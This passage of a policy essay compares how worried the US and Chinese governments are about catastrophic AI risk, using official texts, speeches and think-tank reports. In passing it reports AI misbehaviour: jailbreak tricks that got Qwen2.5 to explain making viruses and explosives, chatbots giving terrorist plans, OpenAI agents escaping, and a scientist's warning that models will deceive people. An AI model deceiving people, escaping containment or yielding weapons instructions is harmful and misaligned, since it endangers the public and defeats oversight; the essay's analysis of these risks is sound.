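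The altered translation is good evidence that the drafters adjusted the Framework for foreigners. They removed a political concern that Beijing would prefer foreigners not to notice. But the concern about losing control of AI is in the Chinese text too, so the alteration doesn't show that Beijing invented that concern for foreign readers.

Some Chinese texts were also clearly meant for officials at home. MIRI quotes an article in *The Economist* on the "third plenum", a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024. The plenum's official report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and called for monitoring of AI safety for the first time. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* concludes from another domestic text, the National Emergency Response Plan, that Chinese authorities are "seriously considering" catastrophic AI risks. That conclusion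 is too strong, because officials can add a risk to a list without much conviction. Party reports also include many items mainly so that officials can later say they had considered a problem.

This doubt hardly applies to the US government, whose officials have lately sounded less worried abroad than at home. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris five months before the White House's Action Plan warned of engineered pathogens. Chinese state media do make the same accusation against American companies. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the calls to an "ulterior motive" of keeping market dominance, and points out that the same companies are adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. That may be a fair complaint about the executives, but they don't speak for the White House.

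The doubt therefore counts mainly against China, and it weakens some of the best Chinese evidence on loss of control, including Xi's speech in Shanghai. Sheehan suggests a way to tell how much. Chinese officials who wanted safety work for their own country's sake would do it without getting anything in return. If they offer more of it only in exchange for looser American controls on chips, they are treating safety as a concession, and he thinks Washington should walk away.

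### Alarmed scientists and unalarmed rulers

Serious critics accept that some eminent Chinese scientists are frightened of AI. The Psychological Defence Agency report, though otherwise very sceptical, calls it "beyond question" that influential Chinese scientists take the risks of superintelligence seriously. In 2025 Andrew Yao warned of existential risks and said that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". The China Media Project objects that the government may not share these scientists' convictions, and that they may be unable to push against its priorities.

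The objection is sound, and some supporters of the symmetry argument forget that it applies in both directions. If Yao's alarm counts as a sign of official thinking, Gao Wen's lack of alarm must count too. Gao sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI and led a Politburo study session on the subject in 2018. On 2 December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't restrict AI because of one worry or another (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

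The United States has the same gap between experts and leaders. According to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Trump likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that won't happen. SCSP quotes him calling efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Beijing was milder but also dismissive when it called American warnings "fearmongering". However, it has given its own worried scientists a place in CnAISDA.

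Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent named weaponisation and "runaway AI" as two risks that demanded the leaders' attention at the Beijing summit in May. So at least one member of Trump's cabinet had spoken of loss of control as a matter for presidents about two months before Xi did so in Shanghai. A speech by Xi commits his government much more than a remark by Bessent commits Trump's, but the remark makes it harder to say that only scientists and executives in America worry about loss of control.

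This doubt applies almost equally to both countries. Anyone who discounts the views of Yao and Zeng as evidence about the Chinese government should also discount the views of Amodei and Altman as evidence about the US government.

### Growth, weak rules and the race

Three other doubts are that China puts growth first, that none of its rules on catastrophe are binding, and that it is racing to build AI anyway. These largely describe one choice, to build AI quickly and restrain it lightly. Counting them as three independent pieces of evidence is a mistake, like counting one slogan repeated by nine ministries as nine pieces of evidence.

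China's AI Plus programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to SCSP. The China Media Project argues that provincial governments and companies often override safety to meet such targets from Beijing. Its example is Hello Auto, a self-driving car venture that launched in June 2025 with plans for 70,000 vehicles by 2027. Later that year, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. A runaway AI model is a very different danger from a badly tested car, but local officials would face similar pressure to ignore warnings about it.

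American officials describe their priorities in nearly the same way. "What we don't want to do is stifle innovation," Bessent said of his talks with Beijing, in a remark that Gizmodo quotes and calls meaningless. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Qi. It is hard to tell from such statements which government is more worried. Each government's actions when growth and safety conflict are better evidence. In 2026, Washington asked OpenAI to limit a release because of what people could do with the model. Beijing has imposed longer delays on its own companies, but mainly for political reasons.

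The doubt about binding rules applies more strongly to China, because the CAC already decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use and could add a biology test to its requirements. *Guided Intelligence* reports that simple tricks in English got Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model, to explain how to make deadly viruses, napalm and the explosive Semtex, but none of the tricks worked in Chinese. Alibaba may have worked harder on Chinese because it is the language in which Chinese officials test models. A later version, Qwen3, seemed to fix many of these faults. But Tech Policy Press cites an evaluation in which another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did. The US government can't claim much credit for that difference, since no federal law required American companies to do better.

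Xi said in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, drew more attention that month than his speech. Trump agreed to AI talks in September and then said he still intended to outpace China. Neither contrast between cooperation and competition proves much, because a government frightened of AI might still race if it feared what its rival would do with the technology.

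A better test is whether a government drops its safety rules in order to race. While trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, the United States used formal analyses of acceptable risk for nuclear technology. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people now use a supposed AI race with China to justify abandoning those methods. By this test Washington looks worse than Beijing, because Trump ended a reporting requirement that covered weapons and self-replication, while China kept its filing rules. But China's rules never covered either danger, so keeping them did little to prevent catastrophe. Overall, the doubt about racing applies equally to both governments.

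### Secrecy and hidden disasters

Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has developed a different objection with several co-authors. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), which he wrote with Hannah Kelley, opens with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. The superpowers had been preoccupied with nuclear war, but the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War came from a flawed reactor, operator mistakes and a government that handled the crisis badly. Drexel and Kelley fear that an AI disaster could begin in China in a similar way.

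CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, gives three reasons why AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China: the Party is pushing AI development hard, has a record of mismanaging crises, and censors information about accidents. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley adds that the state induces "disaster amnesia" to avoid public anger. People who never hear about an accident can't learn from it or demand that officials prevent the next one.

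Government secrecy is easier to challenge publicly in the United States than in China. The US government does keep secrets, including the NSA's benchmark and the testing framework of August 2026, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. But journalists reported that order within weeks, and a Republican senator wrote to the White House to complain. A Chinese legislator would be very unlikely to make such a complaint in public.

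However, the objection is weaker evidence about worry than it appears. Drexel's claims are mostly about where a disaster is likely to happen and how badly officials would handle it, and a government can handle disasters badly while still fearing them. The Party hides accidents because it fears public anger, and that fear also gives it a reason to want fewer accidents. Secrecy does make Chinese concern harder to verify, which is a reason to be less certain whether Beijing is worried.

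Drexel's own advice is also a reason not to read too much into Washington's quieter tone. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025), he judged that China's "deficient safety culture", despite its regulations, was probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. He called America's focus on such risks counterproductive because it put off developing countries, and recommended that Washington extend its lead and say less abroad about the dangers. He therefore assumed that the United States had been visibly concerned. A government that followed his advice would look less concerned afterwards, whatever its officials believed.

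### The missing critics

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that the debate is calm because of state control rather than public consent. She warns against taking at face value a survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Censors have removed articles that asked the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would make creative work worse. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised state surveillance and a proposed national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

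Wang writes that American courts, companies, journalists, unions and parents' groups all influence AI policy and often disagree. The Chinese government has crushed most of the independent organisations that could do the same. People in China can still complain about scams or lost jobs, especially when they frame their complaints as help with responsible governance, but they can't organise those complaints into pressure that the state doesn't control. Wang concludes that the US government shouldn't assume the Chinese government's priorities cover everything that Chinese people worry about.

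Her argument is persuasive about Chinese society, but it also applies to the government. If silence under censorship doesn't show that the public is content, it doesn't show that officials are content either. America's loud debate shows that American society is concerned, but not that the White House is, since a president can dismiss the concerns of protesters, litigants and engineers.

Public opinion also affects how well a politician's words indicate what he believes. American voters are wary of AI, so an American politician might express concern even if he felt none. A Chinese official has no election to win, and the Chinese public says it likes AI, so he has less reason to pretend to be worried at home. His domestic warnings may therefore be slightly better evidence of worry than the same warnings from an American politician. By the same reasoning, Trump's dismissal of the danger is more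 informative because it goes against what many voters want to hear.

Independent critics do affect the government directly, because they can find its failures and force it to respond. The GAO reported that American chatbots had given investigators plans for terrorist attacks, and members of Congress demanded containment rules after OpenAI's agents escaped. Few people in China can do this in public. Concern in Washington can therefore grow outside the White House even when the president isn't worried, while concern in Beijing depends much more on which warnings the leadership chooses to listen to.

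### A checklist of what China lacks

A checklist posted in an online discussion covers what Western observers often look for in China and don't find. The items are a government safety institute, independent evaluators such as METR (an American nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do), scientists who speak publicly about extinction, company plans for dangerous models, and employees who resign in protest or refuse military work. Only the first item directly concerns the government.

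| What the checklist asks for | Is it about the government? | What China had by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety institute | Yes | CnAISDA since February 2025, which doesn't test models |
| Independent evaluators | No | Concordia AI's risk monitor; the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds models |
| Scientists who warn of extinction | No | Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, among others |
| Detailed company plans for dangerous models | No | None from the leading companies by the end of 2025; a framework from the Shanghai laboratory |
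| Protest resignations or refusal of military work | No | No well-known case |

The question about scientists has been settled since 2023, when Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and signed two open letters about the danger. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that Chinese researchers know the Western arguments well, and that younger ones often follow the same debates online. The question about evaluators has had a fairly good answer since Concordia AI began publishing its risk indices.

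China can send CnAISDA to international meetings, but it has no counterpart to CAISI's testing. Pointing to CnAISDA therefore answers the checklist's question about an institute as worded, but it does not resolve most of the doubt behind that question.

Company plans are harder to judge from outside. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. SCSP also argues that Chinese developers worry more about breaking political rules than about distant catastrophes. The lack of known resignations in China is unsurprising, since executives there can disappear after criticising the authorities. Refusals by American companies don't reflect well on the US government either, since the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after one such refusal.

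The checklist is still a sensible guide to which country's laboratories are more likely to build advanced AI safely, which is what its author wanted to know. Independent evaluators and outspoken employees matter a great deal for that. People misuse the checklist only when they treat the whole list as a test of what Xi's government believes.

### Criticisms of Washington, applied to Beijing

A fair comparison should also apply doubts about the United States to China. Critics of the US government say that its concern about AI changes with each president, that companies have bought their way out of regulation, and that policy depends on one man's moods.

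China reverses its AI policies even without elections. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese leaders as tightening control of the industry when they feel strong and loosening it in favor of growth when they feel that China is falling behind. In 2024, TC260 deleted chemical and biological weapons from a draft standard, which was a small reversal under an unchanged leadership. The American reversal of January 2025 was much larger, since it ended a binding duty in a day. The criticism that policy can be reversed therefore applies to both countries, but it is more damaging to Washington because the date of its next change of president is already set.

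Lobbying differs greatly between the two countries. Transformer traces American fear of an AI race to 2017, when China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the contest was at least as important as the space race. Technology companies later promoted the idea of an AI race in Washington, where it became an argument against regulating them.

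Chinese companies can't campaign openly against their government, but they may not need to. State bodies have invested in Zhipu, Moonshot and other developers, according to the Psychological Defence Agency report, and ten of the companies that signed the 2024 safety pledge helped to write the CAC's standard. Local officials advance their careers by building computing centres and showing that people use AI. The economic planner and the industry ministry also push for fast adoption. Commercial interests therefore influence both governments, though outsiders can see more of that influence in Washington.

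Chinese AI policy depends on Xi at least as much as American policy depends on Trump. Congress could in principle pass a law on catastrophic risk over Trump's objections, and three states have already passed laws he doesn't like. CNAS (2026) describes China as a party-state that "does not tolerate independent power centers", and nobody there could pass a law over Xi's objections. Xi's steadier language makes Chinese policy easier to predict for now. But Trump posts his changes of mind publicly, while outsiders would probably learn that Xi had doubts about AI, or had lost interest in it, only when the Party's wording changed.

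### Where the symmetry argument is weakest

If a doubt about China's concern applies equally to the United States, that may show only that neither government has acted on the risk. For example, neither country requires AI developers to test whether their models can provide help with pathogens.

Citing America's record doesn't rebut a claim that is only about China. The CAC's tests leave out biological weapons, for example, whatever US law requires. The comparison is relevant when a critic concludes that China is *less* worried than the United States, or that America may relax because China has. Many critics draw one of these conclusions, including the people whose slogan Tse set out to answer, but the China Media Project mostly doesn't. It criticises Trump's retreat from AI governance and judges Chinese models by how they behave, so pointing out Washington's failings doesn't answer its criticisms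 of China.

Voicing concern is also easier for a country that is behind. When Chinese models lagged far behind American ones, Beijing could warn about the most powerful systems knowing that any limits would fall on American companies first. That is a reason to give China's early warnings less weight, but not to ignore everything Beijing says, because China refused a joint slowdown that would have restrained the leaders most. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes the analyst Lian Jye Su, who describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. A country trying to catch up also loses more by holding back its own model, so if Beijing ever ordered a delay because of what a model could do with a virus, the order would be stronger evidence of concern than a similar American one.

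The comparison also depends on its starting date. People usually make the symmetry argument about the period since January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and that choice favors China. The order was in force for almost 15 of the 37 months between its signing in October 2023 and December 2026, or about 40% of the time. A comparison of the whole period has to include those months, and also the fact that for most of them China said almost nothing at the highest level about loss of control.

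A later starting date makes the US government look more worried by comparison. In the months after April 2026, American officials restrained two companies' models and proposed an incident channel, while Beijing let Chinese companies publish their models. The right period depends on the question. For judging what current leaders believe, recent evidence should count most, and January 2025 is a reasonable starting point for the United States because its leadership changed then. China still has the same leaders it had in 2023 and 2024, so its record from those years is also evidence of what they believe, and a comparison that starts in 2025 for both countries leaves it out.
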